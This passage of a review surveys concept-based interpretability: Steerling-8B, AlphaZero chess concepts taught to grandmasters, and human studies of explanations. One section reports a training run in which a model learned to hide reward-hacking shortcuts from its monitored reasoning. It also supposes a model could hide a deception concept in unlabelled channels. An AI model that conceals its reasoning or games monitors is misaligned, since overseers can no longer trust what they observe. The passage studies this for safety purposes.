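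Removing the residual after training did much less harm. According to the release announcement, it had only a small effect on several benchmarks. These results are compatible, because a model can need the residual while it learns and depend on it less afterwards. The benchmarks are also an easier test than writing, since many only require the model to rank a few given answers.

### Exact contributions, uncertain meanings

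A concept's contribution to a token's score can be calculated exactly even if the concept's label is wrong. Guide Labs gives the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. The calculation correctly predicts how the token's score would change if someone removed the concept, but the label explains only part of the reason for the change.

In the finished model, the sum h̄ always equals h, but only because the residual is defined as whatever the concepts leave out. Even if someone replaced all the concept vectors with random ones, the residual would make up the difference. Guide Labs acknowledges that if the residual contributed most of the sum, the breakdown would be "algebraically exact but practically vacuous".

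The company answers that the training losses keep the residual small and the concepts close to their labels. To measure how well the labels fit, it had a language model compare each concept's label with the tokens that the concept promotes. Steerling-8B averaged 3.77 out of 5, so the labels fit fairly well on average. In a test on a smaller model, the concepts drifted from their labels when training switched entirely to the model's own concept estimates too early, and the model averaged about 2.6 instead of 3.7. Its language ability was unaffected, so benchmark scores would not have revealed the problem.

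Another objection is that the layers that compute h are as hard to read as those of any other language model. If Steerling-8B answers a sum correctly, its concepts might show that "arithmetic" raised the score of the right digit, but not how the model calculated it. Guide Labs accepts this and says that its guarantee covers specific questions, such as how much a concept contributed to a token's score, and does not make the whole model understandable.

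The opaque layers also limited how well people could control the model. To steer Steerling-8B towards a concept, researchers add the concept's vector to the activations of several earlier layers. After the main phase of training, this made the concept appear more strongly than prompting for it did, but the writing got much worse. On a scale from 0 to 2 that combines concept strength and writing quality, steering scored 1.02 and prompting 1.16. Some of the rarer concepts did not activate at any steering strength. Guide Labs explained that the model's training had not included such additions. Further training that included them raised the steering score to 1.15.

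### Training a model to look readable

A forum post about the release, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects to the whole approach, arguing that training activations to match labelled concepts could make a model look interpretable even if those concepts have no effect on its decisions. The post calls this an example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", which means training a model on the same signals that people use to monitor it. If training rewards the model for making those signals look right, they may no longer reveal what it is doing.

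Google had a problem of this kind with a model's written reasoning. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts, or ways of getting a good grade without doing the task properly, accidentally applied to the reasoning as well. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words related to shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

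In a similar run without the penalty on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts appeared in the model's reasoning about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. The run was small and not part of any released model, but it shows that training can make a model's reasoning look better while its behaviour gets worse.

Guide Labs' main defence is that Steerling-8B's concepts are part of the calculation that produces each token. Written reasoning has no such fixed connection to the answer. The defence answers the forum post's claim as worded, because a concept with a nonzero contribution affects the token's score. It does not rule out a weaker objection, that the earlier layers determine the word and the concepts then provide a plausible explanation for it.

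Google's penalty also gave the model an incentive to hide its shortcuts, whereas Steerling-8B's concept loss rewards it for identifying what a passage is about, which creates no obvious incentive to hide anything. That could change if, as Guide Labs suggests, future training rewards models based on which concepts they use to make decisions. If such training penalised the model for using a concept of deceiving users, the model might learn to keep that concept's score low and carry the same information in the residual or in one of its 101,196 unlabelled concepts.

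## New chess concepts from AlphaZero, taught to grandmasters

People already had all the concepts that Guide Labs reported from Steerling-8B. Schut and colleagues searched the chess program AlphaZero for new ones, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

### Familiar concepts in a self-taught program

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure. The network takes a chess position and gives a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the game's outcome. The search procedure uses the network to explore sequences of moves, then chooses a move based on the results. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without using human games.

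McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, tested whether AlphaZero's network represented concepts that chess players use. They expressed each concept as a function of the position, such as one that returns 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. They took some of these functions from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, and wrote another 116 themselves. They then trained linear probes to predict each concept from each layer of the network, at many points in its training.

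The probes recovered many of the concepts, at least in part. Their accuracy often stayed low for the first 32,000 of a million training steps and then rose quickly. The network's piece values also approached those in beginners' books. It learned to value material before mobility and king safety.

Probes can find only concepts that somebody has already defined, and the results suggested that AlphaZero had others. Probe accuracy usually stopped rising about halfway through the network, so the later layers were either choosing moves or computing concepts the probes did not cover. When McGrath and colleagues factorised the activations without labels, most of the factors in the later layers remained unexplained. They ended by asking whether people could learn something new from the network, and several of them later worked on the 2025 study.

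### Searching for the idea behind a plan

Schut and colleagues wanted concepts that explain a sequence of moves. From any position, AlphaZero's search produces a preferred line of play and many worse ones. If a concept such as "active pieces" is the reason for the preferred line, its score should be higher along that line than along a worse one. Let zₜ⁺ be a layer's activation after t moves of the preferred line, and zₜ⁻ the activation after t moves of the worse line. The concept vector v is the solution to this problem:

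minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ for every t ≤ T

Here ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries. Minimising it pushes most entries to zero, which reflects the requirement that a concept contain nothing irrelevant. A vector of zeros also satisfies the inequalities as written, so a useful search needs a minimum gap between the scores.

Suppose that gap is 1 and the layer has two neurons. After one move, the activations are (3, 1) on the preferred line and (2, 0.5) on the worse one. After two moves, they are (4, 1) and (2, 2). The vector (0.8, 0.4) scores the preferred line higher by 1.0 and then by 1.2, so it qualifies, with a total size of 1.2. The vector (1, 0) also qualifies, with gaps of 1 and 2, and the search returns it because its total size is smaller, at 1.

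For plans that work by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality. They ignored pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, because the choice between them may be arbitrary. They also added worse lines that branch off later in the preferred one. Each added line provides more inequalities, which makes the vector less likely to fit noise or mix several concepts.

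Schut and colleagues chose to search layers 19 and 23 of AlphaZero's network after comparing positions from its games with positions from grandmasters' games. They passed both sets through the network and counted the independent directions that each set's activations covered. In layer 19, the count was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games. In layer 23, which helps choose the move, the counts were 6,771 and 6,544. The raw positions showed no such difference, with counts of 728 and 730.

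They also restricted the search to positions where two versions of AlphaZero chose different moves. The versions were 75 points apart on chess's Elo rating scale, so the stronger one should score about 61% against the other. This favours ideas that AlphaZero learned late in training.

### Testing whether a concept can be taught

Many of the resulting vectors represented known ideas or applied to only one position. The researchers first kept only the concepts that another program could learn from examples. The examples for each vector were further positions in which the same inequalities held. The program that learned from them was the latest earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished program on fewer than 20% of the test positions, so it could already play chess but seemed not to have learned the concept.

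The student trained on some of the positions, adjusting its move probabilities πₛ towards the finished program's probabilities πₜ by minimising

Σₓ KL( πₜ(x), πₛ(x) )

KL again measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. If the finished program gives two moves probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 while the student gives each 0.5, KL is 0.19. It is zero when the probabilities match. The researchers then measured how often the student's top move matched the finished program's in positions the student had not been trained on.

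The control was the same student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Students trained on a concept's examples improved more on that concept. In 50 passes through a small set of examples, they reached a level that AlphaZero had needed 10,000 to 250,000 training iterations to reach through self-play. But they also improved more than the control students on random positions, so the examples taught them something about chess in general as well as about the concept.

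This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. Schut and colleagues link that figure to the 20% rule for choosing the student, so some candidates may have failed for lack of a suitable student rather than because the concept was unteachable.

### Testing whether a concept is new

The second filter compared each vector with the directions most prominent in AlphaZero's games and in human games. It rebuilt the vector as closely as possible from the first k directions of each set. The novelty score was the squared error using the human directions minus the squared error using AlphaZero's. For example, with the vector (3, 4) and k = 1, if the main direction in AlphaZero's games is (0, 1), the rebuilt vector is (0, 4) and the squared error is 9. If the main direction in human games is (1, 0), the rebuilt vector is (3, 0) and the squared error is 16. The novelty score is then 16 − 9 = 7. A concept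 passed only if its score was positive at every k the researchers tried.

The second filter removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving about 1.7% of the original candidates. It is the weaker test because it compares games rather than what players know, and a grandmaster may understand an idea that rarely comes up in human games. The vectors also came from positions in AlphaZero's own games, which may have made them easier to rebuild from those games.

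### A queen for a bishop and a knight

In one of the puzzles that passed both filters, White has to decide where to put a bishop. The grandmaster chose e3, a natural square that helps control the centre. AlphaZero chose g5, two squares further along the same diagonal. Black then pushes a pawn from h7 to h6 to drive the bishop away, and the bishop retreats to e3. The position is now the same as after the grandmaster's move, except that Black's pawn is on h6.

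That pawn matters a few moves later, after Black castles and puts the king behind it. White captures on d4 with a knight and then with the queen. Black moves a knight to let a bishop attack the queen. White gives up the queen for that knight and bishop, which is 9 points for 6 by the usual count. But White stands better because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king exposed, whereas White would be losing if the pawn were still on h7.

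A second puzzle for the same concept looks quite different. White makes a quiet queen move and, in one continuation, later sacrifices the pawn in front of its king to open the position. The grandmaster missed both ideas and called the pawn move "not natural" after seeing AlphaZero's analysis.

Schut and colleagues concede that it is not obvious what the two puzzles have in common. They describe the concept as exploiting an opponent's weaknesses for strategic and preventive purposes, often by improving the placement of one's own pieces. This description is general enough to fit a great deal of good chess. They also related the concept's vector to those of known concepts and found links to gaining space and recapturing pieces. These links give a rough idea of what the concept involves, but a player could not use them to choose a move.

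### The trial with four grandmasters

The researchers therefore taught with examples alone. Each grandmaster first tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers randomly split the puzzles between the first and last phases and never told the players which puzzles shared a concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

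| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

All four grandmasters improved, and their combined score rose from 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). Almost half of the gain came from the first grandmaster, while the fourth solved only one more puzzle than before. Each player had a different set of concepts, 13 in all. Scores rose on eight of them, stayed the same on three and fell on two. On the concept with the bishop and queen moves, the score rose from 0 of 4 to 2 of 4.

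The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 and call the gain statistically significant, but that standard error is too small for their results. There were eight rises, three ties and two falls, with a net gain of 11 puzzles. Whole-number changes that fit this pattern have a standard error of at least 0.32, so the average is at most about 2.7 standard errors above zero, not 7. A cruder test uses only the direction of each change. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would happen about 11% of the time. The trial therefore gives some evidence of improvement, but much less than the published standard error implies.

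### What the grandmasters may have learned

Even if the improvement is real, the players may not have learned the concepts. The student program was compared with a control trained on random positions, but the grandmaster trial had no control group that studied unrelated AlphaZero games. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that seeing the solutions may have primed the players to look for complicated, counterintuitive moves in general. They think this is less likely with world champions, who look for such moves anyway. But in the bishop puzzle, the grandmaster chose the natural move and was wrong. After seeing a dozen solutions, a player could learn to distrust natural moves without understanding what any group of puzzles had in common.

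Another uncertainty is that the scores measure agreement with AlphaZero. In some puzzles, AlphaZero's plan is the only one that keeps White's advantage, so agreement is a fair test. In others, a second move might be just as good. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times and compared the networks' choices in a well-known opening where many players consider two replies equally good. Two networks gave one reply a probability of about 90%, and the other two strongly favoured the alternative. AlphaZero's first choice can therefore differ between training runs. The grandmaster trial did not measure whether the players won more games afterwards.

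It is also unclear how far the concepts apply beyond familiar kinds of position. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) points out that the AlphaZero study used only standard chess. It examines another strong chess network, whose play drops to nearly amateur level in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting positions. AlphaZero's play may drop less, but nobody has tested whether its discovered concepts still work in Chess960.

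Schut and colleagues call the trial a proof of concept and recommend a larger one. The first trial shows that their search can produce puzzles that world champions find difficult and instructive. To support the stronger claim that the players acquired concepts no human had, researchers would need to compare them with players who study other good AlphaZero moves.

### Learning from machines without extracted concepts

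Go players have studied strong programs' moves for years without any concept vectors. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites 2023 work by Minkyu Shin and co-authors, who found that human players improved after AlphaGo. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026), Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues looked for a change in style in professional games from 1980 to 2026. They measured what they call strategic tension, which is high when a single move can affect many groups of stones and contested areas at once.

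Professional Go games had more tension after 2016 than before, close to the level in a strong Go program's games. This fits the idea that players learned from machines to leave more conflicts unresolved. But the rise began around 2008, eight years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Cerioli and colleagues connect the early part of the rise to the weaker programs of that period, although a record of past games cannot rule out other causes. Higher tension also doesn't necessarily mean better play, since beginners' games have more of it than masters' games.

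If players can pick up new habits just by studying a program's games, the grandmasters might have improved just as much with any well-chosen AlphaZero positions. Concept vectors would then be useful mainly for choosing examples.

### Concepts written as short programs

Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, have language models write each concept as a short program that takes a position and returns true or false. This avoids the problem of describing a vector. Their method, BinProp, tests each proposed concept on 100,000 winning and 100,000 losing positions. It keeps the ones that are true more often in winning positions and do not overlap too much with concepts it already has. To explain a move, BinProp selects the concepts that best separate positions that follow that move from positions that follow a weaker one.

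Press and Golubev score each explanation on three groups of positions the language model has not seen: those that follow the good move, those that follow the weaker move, and those that follow the good move but include a later mistake that throws the advantage away. An explanation's score is its accuracy on the group where it does worst. In one case, "Black has a pawn on d6" separated the first two groups but was also true after the later mistake, so it did not explain the advantage. When they asked Claude Fable 5 for concepts directly, its average score was 3.1%. With BinProp it was 29.6%, the best of the eight models they tested, but explanations were still wrong on average for about 70% of the positions in their worst group.

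Fifteen titled players compared the two kinds of explanation and picked BinProp's in 59.9% of 232 choices. The uncertainty range, 48.5% to 70.9%, includes 50%, so they may have had no real preference. The test did not measure whether the explanations improved anyone's play.

Many of BinProp's concepts are familiar, such as having more material or both bishops, but a few are not. One is true if the proportion of legal moves that could lose the piece being moved is at least 12 percentage points higher for the opponent. Players have no common name for this, but anyone can read the definition and check it. Unlike AlphaZero's vectors, these concepts do not come from inside a chess engine. Press and Golubev say that their score measures how well a concept separates good positions from bad ones, not whether the engine uses it.

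*Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) introduces QUEEN, a language model trained to play chess and explain its moves. It plays at the level of a typical grandmaster, and other language models judged its explanations to be fluent and nearly as coherent as those of a much larger model. But fluency is a poor guide to how much a player can learn from an explanation. In an example from *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026), a Go-playing language model said that its move neutralised Black's attack and established a solid base. A Go player would normally have said that the move cut the connection between Black's stones. The model's description was not exactly wrong, but it gave a learner little to use.

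### From games to science

Researchers hope to learn from scientific models in the same way. *Glyph* (Holland, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses sparse autoencoders to extract features from models of clinical data, matches them to coded medical concepts and assesses their value for discovery. *Discovery of a Hematopoietic Manifold in scGPT* (2026) extracts a working algorithm from the internals of a model of single-cell data. The algorithm analyses how blood cells develop, and the paper reports that it is competitive with existing methods. People can reuse such an algorithm even if they gain no new concept from it.

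*From Observation to Insight* (2026) describes a mixed record for similar efforts in science and argues that interpretability methods explain the model rather than the world. This matters less in chess, because the rules are fixed and researchers can check an idea by playing on from the position. A feature in a medical model might reflect a disease or only the way one hospital records its patients, and researchers would need new data or an experiment to find out which.

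Methods for finding new concepts are also hard to test when nobody knows the right answers. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) deals with this by checking whether its method rediscovers concepts that biologists and others already have. Passing that test makes the method more credible, but an unfamiliar feature still needs separate evidence that it is real and that people can learn to use it.

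## Experiments on whether people understand machine concepts

In 1988, Michie proposed three standards for machine learning. In weak learning, a program predicts better as it sees more data. In strong learning, it also states in symbols what it has learned. In ultra-strong learning, it teaches what it has learned to people, who then perform better than they would after studying the same examples by themselves. Most neural networks meet the weak standard, and a logic learner that prints its rules meets the strong one. Only an experiment with people can test the ultra-strong standard, and the first such experiments came almost thirty years later.

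### Measuring what an explanation adds

The usual measure compares two groups from the same population. One group studies a set of examples E. The other studies an explanation that a program M produced from those examples. Both groups then answer new questions. The effect of the explanation is

E_ex = C_ex − C

where C_ex is the mean score of the group with the explanation and C is the mean score of the group without it. If the groups score 70% and 55%, the effect is 15 percentage points. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, call an explanation beneficial if the effect is positive and harmful if it is negative. The comparison matters because people also learn from examples and practice. The grandmaster trial had no self-study group, so it could not measure this effect.

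### Family relations without their names

In *How does Predicate Invention affect Human Comprehensibility?*, Schmid, Zeller and colleagues tested whether an invented relation makes a logic program easier to understand. In April 2016, 78 students who had taken a course in the programming language Prolog read programs for four family relations, each under the name "p". Some students saw "mother" and "father" in the rules, and others saw "q1" and "q2" instead. Two of each student's four programs used an invented relation, "p1", which meant "parent". The students answered seven questions about each program, such as whether p held between two people in a family tree. They also had to give p a meaningful name.

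The invented relation, "p1", did not help in general. The best sign of a benefit came from the great-grandparent program, which it shortens from eight rules to three. Among students who saw "q1" and "q2" and had not yet tried to name "p1", it raised scores by about 1.6 questions out of seven (p = 0.09, so chance alone would produce a difference at least this large 9% of the time).

Students who recognised a relation understood its program better:

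| Relation | Students who named it correctly | Their mean score out of 7 | Mean score with a wrong name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 28 of 78 | 6.68 | 5.15 |
| Grandparent | 50 of 78 | 6.56 | 5.04 |
| Great-grandparent | 54 of 78 | 6.76 | 5.78 |
| Ancestor | 32 of 78 | 5.75 | 3.08 |

This does not show that finding a name causes understanding. Asking students to think of a name before they answered the questions did not generally improve their scores. More likely, a student who has understood a program can both name it and use it.

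The students already knew all four relations from everyday life. In December 2016 the same researchers made the grandparent relation unfamiliar by disguising it as an invented chemistry problem. Of 22 students who tried to work out the rule from examples, one succeeded. The other 21 averaged 1.76 correct answers out of seven. After they read the four rules that a logic learner had found, their average rose to 5.24. Another 21 students, who saw the rules without first trying to work them out, averaged 4.33.

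Comparing the separate groups gives an effect of 2.57 questions, or 37 percentage points, so the program met Michie's ultra-strong standard. The size of the effect is less certain because the students without rules scored below 3, the average expected from random guessing. The test offered "don't know" as an answer, so part of the gain may reflect a greater willingness to answer. The experiment shows that people can apply a rule they could not find themselves, but it does not show that they can understand a concept the machine invented, because none of the four rules contained an invented relation.

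### A game in which explanations helped and harmed

Ai and colleagues taught people a disguised version of noughts and crosses. The nine squares became nine territories on three islands, each marked with resources. A player won by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. They disguised the game because explanations had made no consistent difference in three earlier trials with the ordinary version, which many adults already played well.

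A logic learner had found rules for winning in one, two or three moves. The rules use the idea of a pair, which is two of the three territories needed to win, with the third still free. For example, a player can win in two moves by creating two pairs with one move and leaving the opponent with none, because the opponent can block only one pair.

Participants answered 15 questions, trained on nine positions and then answered 15 more. Everyone saw the correct moves during training, and one group also saw the rules as text and pictures. The researchers recruited 90 people online and analysed 58 whose initial scores were average, 29 in each group.

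The explanations improved performance on wins in two moves (p = 0.028) but made no difference to wins in one. On wins in three moves, people given explanations scored lower after training than before (p = 0.005). Ai and colleagues concluded that these explanations had left people worse off than self-study would have.

Another 30 participants from the same sample wrote down the reasons for some of their moves. Nobody gave a good explanation of the strategy for winning in three, although about half of the moves they described were correct. A correct move is therefore weak evidence that a player can state the rule behind it.

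### The cost of following an explanation

Ai and colleagues explain this pattern with what they call a cognitive window, which sets two limits on useful explanations. One is the length of the rules a person has to learn. If people build rules from m templates and p known relations, with at most j conditions per rule, the number of possible programs with n rules is

mⁿ · p^((1+j)n)

The game has four templates, two relations and at most two conditions per rule. These allow 1,024 programs with two rules, about a million with four and about 34 billion with seven. Written out in full, the strategy for winning in three moves takes seven rules. From the written answers, the researchers estimated that the online participants could manage about two rules and a small group of students about four. Someone who learns only part of a seven-rule strategy may play worse than someone who simply studies the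 board.

The other limit is the effort of applying the rules. Ai and colleagues estimate it by counting the symbols a person must keep in mind at each step. A board counts as 10, one for the board itself and one for each square. Considering one move counts as 34, made up of 12 for the question of where to move, 21 for the boards before and after the move, and 1 for the result. An explanation can help only if following it takes less effort than solving the problem with the basic rules of the game.

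The rule for winning in one move fails this test because it amounts to making a winning move, which players would look for anyway. The rule for winning in two moves saves effort because counting pairs takes much less work than going through the opponent's replies. The rule for winning in three moves would also save effort, but it is too long to learn.

The window fits the game's results well, partly because the researchers estimated the limit on length from the same trial. The symbol count is also crude because it treats the board as something players must remember, even though they can see it on the screen.

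The sorting study that produced the relation "merger_1" provides a separate test. Ai and colleagues asked people to sort fruits by weight, using a balance that compared two at a time. Some participants saw explanations of how to merge two ordered rows of fruit. The window predicts no benefit from these explanations, because the machine's rules for merging take no less effort than the basic method.

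The researchers recruited 124 people and analysed the 79 who scored near the average on a reasoning test, in four groups of about 20. Half learned to merge before they learned to sort, and the others learned to sort first. A perfectly sorted row scored 1, and a row such as 1, 2, 6, 3, 4, 5 scored 0.66. Learning to merge first improved sorting (p = 0.001), but the explanations had no significant effect on either task. This is what the window predicts, although a modest benefit could easily have gone undetected in groups of 20.

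Explanations may have influenced how people sorted. Among people who learned merging first, those given explanations increased their use of quick sort, an efficient method that splits a row around one item, from 17.5% of attempts in training to 23.8% in the test. Those without explanations increased their use of merge sort from 2.5% to 10%. Oddly, explanations of merging did not produce the larger shift to merge sort. At least a quarter of the test attempts in these groups matched no known method.

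### Explanations that language models rated highly

Researchers wrote the explanation templates for the game and the sorting study by hand, which requires an expert's time for every new subject area. In a trial first posted in 2025, Muggleton and colleagues automated the writing. A logic learner produced a program, two language models described the code, and a third combined their descriptions into an explanation in plain English. Three language models then rated the explanation on qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy, depth and level of detail.

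The task was to find a faulty part in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. The best test splits the suspects evenly. If a fraction q of the suspects falls on one side, the test provides

−q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂ (1 − q)

bits of information. With eight equally likely suspects, a test that separates four from four gives 1 bit, one that separates two from six gives 0.81, and one that separates a single suspect from the other seven gives 0.54. Participants had to choose the first test in 15 problems. Five were about circuits, five about blocked water pipes and five about finding a number in an ordered list. All of them have the same underlying solution, so the trial also tested whether people could transfer what they had learned.

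Of the 144 people analysed, 40 taught themselves, 62 read explanations from the language models and 42 read short explanations written by experts. The groups did not differ significantly on circuits (p = 0.32), pipes (p = 0.85) or lists (p = 0.41).

The researchers then looked separately at 56 people who had done well on their first problem. In this subgroup, people did better on circuits with the expert explanations than with self-study (p = 0.046) or the language models' explanations (p = 0.038). The language models' explanations again did no better than self-study. Muggleton and colleagues had not planned this analysis, and they also divided participants by reading time and problems by difficulty. With so many comparisons, a few small p-values are weak evidence. The researchers suggest that the expert texts helped because they were brief and focused on the main rule.

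The language model judges had preferred the automated explanations to the handwritten templates from the game and sorting studies, including the templates that had helped people win in two moves. They also gave high scores to some explanations that ignored the structure of the circuit, a serious error that the researchers found when they checked by hand. The judges used the short expert texts as reference answers, so their ratings do not directly compare those texts with the automated explanations. The trial therefore shows that a high rating does not guarantee learning, but it does not show that the judges would have ranked the two kinds of explanation in the wrong order. The judges were models from early 2025, and newer ones might notice errors more reliably.

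### How many concepts people can recognise

A concept bottleneck model usually gives people a list of concept names without definitions, and they have to recognise each concept in a picture. Ramaswamy and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations*, tested this with 125 people recruited online. Participants saw a photograph of a scene and marked which concepts on a list were present. A program used their marks to score four possible classes, and the highest-scoring class was the predicted model answer. A comparison group saw ten example images per class instead of concepts.

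| Explanation | Median time per image | Share of present concepts recognised | Model's answer predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 11.6 seconds | not applicable | 60.0% |

The researchers had chosen only photographs for which the recorded concepts led to the model's answer. Anyone who marked the same concepts would have scored 100%, so more than a third of the predictions failed because people marked different concepts in the picture from those recorded. Concepts gave little or no advantage over example images, which took less time.

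Participants also chose how many concepts they wanted in an explanation, knowing that shorter explanations matched the model less often. Of the participants, 28% chose eight concepts, 33% chose 16, 21% chose 32 and only 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using fewer than 32. That limit reflects how many concepts people will tolerate, but participants were already worse at recognizing concepts when there were 16 than when there were eight. Many models use far more than 32. The bird models of 2020 use 112 concepts, and Steerling-8B can use 160 for a single token.

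### Decisions made with a model's help

Someone who understands an explanation should be able to tell when to follow a model and when to overrule it. In 2025, Sinha and Zhang still described the effectiveness of human interventions as an open question. Bogani, Debole and colleagues addressed it in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026), which reports two studies with a total of 705 participants. They limited each model to six concepts so that people would not have to read long lists.

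In the first study, 363 people judged whether emails were fraudulent, a familiar task with somewhat subjective concepts such as "time pressure". Each person saw ten emails, of which the model classified eight correctly. People working alone were right 76% of the time. Accuracy was 81% for people who saw the model's answer, and 83% both for those who also saw its concepts and for those who could change the concepts as well. All three kinds of help improved accuracy, but they did not differ significantly from one another.

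On emails the model got wrong, people who saw its concepts but could not change them were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only its answer (p = 0.047). This is the benefit supporters of readable models hope for, but each person saw only two such emails.

In the other study, 342 people distinguished two species of sparrow by features such as a striped chest. The birds were less familiar than emails, but the concepts describing them were more objective. Across both studies, Bogani and colleagues found that concept bottleneck models, especially ones that let people change concepts, could improve on both unaided judgement and a model that gives only its answer. The improvement occurred only when people found the task difficult, could easily identify the concepts and changed them.

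The condition in which participants could change concepts is hard to interpret because they chose whether to do so, and those who did may have been more careful from the start. The researchers also excluded 209 of the 551 people recruited for the bird study, mostly for failing attention checks or switching to other browser tabs too often, so the results apply to attentive users.

Furby and colleagues found no significant gain in accuracy from interventions in their dermatology and blackjack studies, but people agreed with a concept bottleneck model more often than with an ordinary network. The researchers treated agreement as a sign of trust, and some of that trust was misplaced. Agreement alone cannot make a person working with a model more accurate than the model itself, because someone who always follows a model that is right 80% of the time will also be right 80% of the time.

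In the blackjack study, only 23 of the 52 people who could change concepts did so. About 65% of their changes were to a model the researchers deliberately made less accurate, which suggests that people intervene more when they notice mistakes. Furby and colleagues also describe an earlier document recommender, in which people's edits to concepts improved the recommendations by 20% to 47%. That task may suit interventions better because users know what they want to read, whereas a patient's diagnosis does not depend on the doctor's preferences.

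### Evidence from medicine

Trials with clinicians are small and often measure opinions. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found six studies of concept-based explanations. In the largest, 46 participants at six hospitals judged explanations based on anatomical landmarks and image quality to be useful in 75% of cases. In another, five gastroenterologists preferred concept-based explanations to ones that highlight influential parts of an image. Neither result shows that the explanations improved diagnoses.

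Studies of prostate scans come closer to testing that. Ten radiologists rated highlighted images poorly for trust, clarity and usefulness, mainly because the highlights were in the wrong places. In a companion study, also with ten participants, highlighting did not help radiologists find lesions. A third study gave seven radiologists interactive concept-based explanations and reported better understanding, more trust and more accurate scoring of the scans.

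The review presents this contrast as evidence that the type of explanation matters. That is plausible, but the studies also differed in design, and seven radiologists are too few to settle the question. The dermatology trial had a less encouraging result.

### Which automatic scores match human results

Human trials are slow and expensive, so most researchers rely on scores that a computer can calculate. Of these scores, length has the best support. People recognised concepts better on shorter lists, and the longest game strategy did the most harm. But length doesn't capture every kind of difficulty. The "ancestor" program is about as short as the one for "grandparent", yet students scored much lower on it. It is recursive, so a reader has to apply the same rule repeatedly. Students also saw it last in the experiment, when they may have been tired.

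*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) uses the findings of Ramaswamy and colleagues to create an automatic score based on the share of explanations with at most K concepts. Most of the paper's own explanations have eight or fewer. In the study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, people predicted the model's answer about equally well with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only their recognition of concepts clearly improved with shorter lists. The paper nevertheless justifies its target by saying that people were most accurate with eight concepts. The score therefore favors explanations that people are more willing to read, but it doesn't test whether people understand them.

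Simulated interventions are a poorer guide than human trials to how much people gain from correcting a model, because a real person has to notice the mistake, know the correct value and decide whether to accept the new answer. The simulations show how much a perfectly informed user could gain, and the human trials found smaller gains or none.

An easier alternative is to record how long people take. In Schmid and colleagues' experiment, students who spent longer on a program tended to score lower, but the correlation was −0.38, so time accounted for only about 14% of the variation in scores. Recording time could help designers find confusing explanations before running a full comprehension test, though they would still need people to read the explanations.
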